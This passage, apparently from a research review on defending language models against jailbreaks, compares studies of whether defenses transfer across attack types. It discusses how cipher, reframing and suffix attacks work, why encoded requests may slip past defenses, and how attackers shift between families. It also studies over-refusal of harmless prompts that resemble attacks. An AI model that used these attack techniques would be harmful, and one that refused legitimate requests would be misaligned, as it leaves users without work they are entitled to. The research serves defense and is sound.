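How much of this protection will carry over to new attacks depends partly on whether jailbreaks exploit the same weakness. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) found signs that many do. For each type of jailbreak, they calculated the average change in a model's activations when a plain harmful request was replaced with its jailbroken version. The changes for different types pointed in similar directions, with average similarities from 0.49 to 0.66 in four models, where 0 means unrelated directions and 1 means identical ones.

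They then subtracted the change for one type of jailbreak while the model processed successful examples of another. The model often refused, even when one type was fluent role-play and the other an optimized suffix. Random changes of the same size had much less effect. In most of the models, successful jailbreaks also weakened the internal signal that a request was harmful.

Kirch, Field and Casper (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, concluded instead that different attack methods exploit different features of the prompt. Using 10,800 attempts with 35 attack methods on Gemma 7B, they trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether an attempt would succeed. A linear probe was right 93% of the time on methods it had trained on, but only 64% of the time on average on methods left out of its training. Guessing would be right half the time.

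The two studies addressed different questions, so both may be right. Jailbreaks may share a general effect on the model's signal of harm, while the details that decide whether an attempt works differ between methods. Ball and colleagues found no clear relationship between how much a jailbreak weakened that signal and how often it succeeded. Their subtraction test is also limited, because if the subtraction pushes the model toward refusal in general, it would stop many jailbreaks whether or not they exploit the same weakness.

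Neither study settles what happens with ciphers. Ball and colleagues left out Base64 and ROT13. Kirch and colleagues reported transfer only for the nine methods that succeeded at least 10% of the time, and of those, only letter swapping and optimized suffixes disguise or garble the text. A cipher may produce a weak signal of harm because the model has not yet decoded the request when it finishes reading it. Defenses that act at that point, including ReFAT, might then miss a request that the model decodes later in its reasoning.

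Transfer can be almost perfect when all the attacks have one narrow aim. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests a detector for attempts to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. The researchers trained it on three of four attack families at a time, and it still caught an average of 99.98% of the attacks from the fourth, without false alarms. The detector may have learned to recognize the aim that all these attacks share. Harmful requests in general have far more varied aims, which may be one reason transfer was so much weaker in the study of Gemma.

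### Legitimate requests that resemble attacks

Even if training on pretexts carries over well, it may cause the model to refuse more harmless messages than training on ciphers does. Suppose a service gets 200 messages in cipher and 10,000 questions about a dangerous subject that give a professional reason, and 100 in each group are harmful. If the model refuses 90% of the harmful messages and 5% of the harmless ones in both groups, it blocks 90 attacks in each. But it wrongly refuses 5 messages in cipher and 495 questions that give a professional reason.

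Adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to the training data can lower the 5%, as it did with WildJailbreak. But it can't help a model tell the nurse from the impostor when their messages are identical. Without other information, such as the rest of the conversation or proof of the nurse's job, a model that refuses the impostor one percentage point more often will also refuse the nurse one percentage point more often.

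A model can score well on a benchmark that contains only attacks by refusing too much. In tests by Obidov and colleagues, models that received ordinary fine-tuning on 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts rejected 96% of attacks, almost the same as with AttentionSwitch. But the fine-tuned models answered only 25% of ordinary instructions, compared with 98% with AttentionSwitch. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) warns that some developers may train a system to recognize the style of a jailbreak and reject prompts in that style even when they are harmless.

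Training on more examples can also lead a model to refuse more harmless prompts. When Obidov and colleagues used 120 examples instead of 30, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 3.4% to 1.0%, but refusals of harmless prompts that sound dangerous rose from 10% to 13%. Yin and colleagues, who designed a defense that checks a prompt's structure and meaning, consider this a general problem with guard classifiers, because covering more attacks can encourage stricter decisions and more wrong refusals.

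### Dividing a training budget

In the earlier invented example of 100 encoded and 100 reframed attempts, 40% of the encoded attempts and 30% of the reframed ones succeed before training. A team can put its whole training budget into one family or split it between the two. Suppose encoded attacks are easier to defend against, and training on one family does nothing for the other.

| Use of the budget | Encoded success rate | Reframed success rate | Successes if nobody switches | Successes if everybody switches |
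|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on encodings | 4% | 30% | 34 | 60 |
| All on reframing | 40% | 15% | 55 | 80 |
| Divided | 14% | 22% | 36 | 44 |

If no attackers switch families, the team should put its whole budget into encodings. If all of them can move to whichever family works better, the team should divide the budget, because only the higher of the two success rates matters. The team minimizes Σ (*nᵢ* × *pᵢ*) in the first case and N × max(*pᵢ*) in the second, where *nᵢ* is the number of attempts using family *i*, *pᵢ* is that family's success rate, and N is the total number of attempts. Dividing the budget is better once more than about 11% of attackers switch.

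Transfer and over-refusal can also change which budget is best. If training on reframing also cut the success rate of encodings from 40% to 20%, spending the whole budget on reframing would leave 40 successes when all attackers switch, fewer than the divided budget would leave. Over-refusal matters if, for example, the divided budget causes 100 more wrong refusals than training on encodings alone. If all attackers switch, the divided budget prevents 16 more successes, which is about six extra wrong refusals for each success prevented. If none switch, it causes the same extra refusals and allows two more successful attacks.

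The argument for continuing to train on encodings is that a program can easily generate the training data by converting any harmful request into dozens of formats, and few legitimate users will notice the extra refusals. If a developer stops, an old attack may also work again on the next model. Zhu and colleagues collected many ciphers from experienced red-teamers, which is a good reason to keep testing for ciphers. The argument is strongest for simple, known formats, because formats can be stacked in too many combinations to cover.

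Shifting adversarial training toward reframing and combined attacks makes sense if those attacks now cause most of the harm. *SoK* (2026), a review that compares attacks across models, found that the most broadly effective ones used human-designed strategies or several rounds of conversation. Training against reframing and combinations requires more varied data than a list of formats, as well as harmless prompts that resemble attacks. The results with WildJailbreak and natural prompts suggest that this training can protect models substantially, but mostly against attacks similar to those in the data.

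A third approach is to accept that training will miss some attacks and use classifiers and quick updates to handle them. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* describes a continuous form of updating, in which one model searches for new jailbreak strategies and another learns to resist them. In the first round, the attacking model succeeded 73% of the time against RR, one of the hardened versions of Llama 3 that people had broken in conversation. Its attacks also worked 57% of the time on LAT, another of those versions. A fixed defense may therefore not stay effective for long.

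A classifier is easier to update than the main model, and one that judges the subject of an answer can block some attacks it has never seen. But an update usually comes after someone has noticed the attack. If a new jailbreak succeeds ten times a day, a fix after three days allows 30 successes and a fix after two months allows about 600. A three-day delay may be acceptable for fraud or spam, but even one success may be too many when the instructions could help someone build a biological weapon, so quick updates can't replace protection that works the first time.
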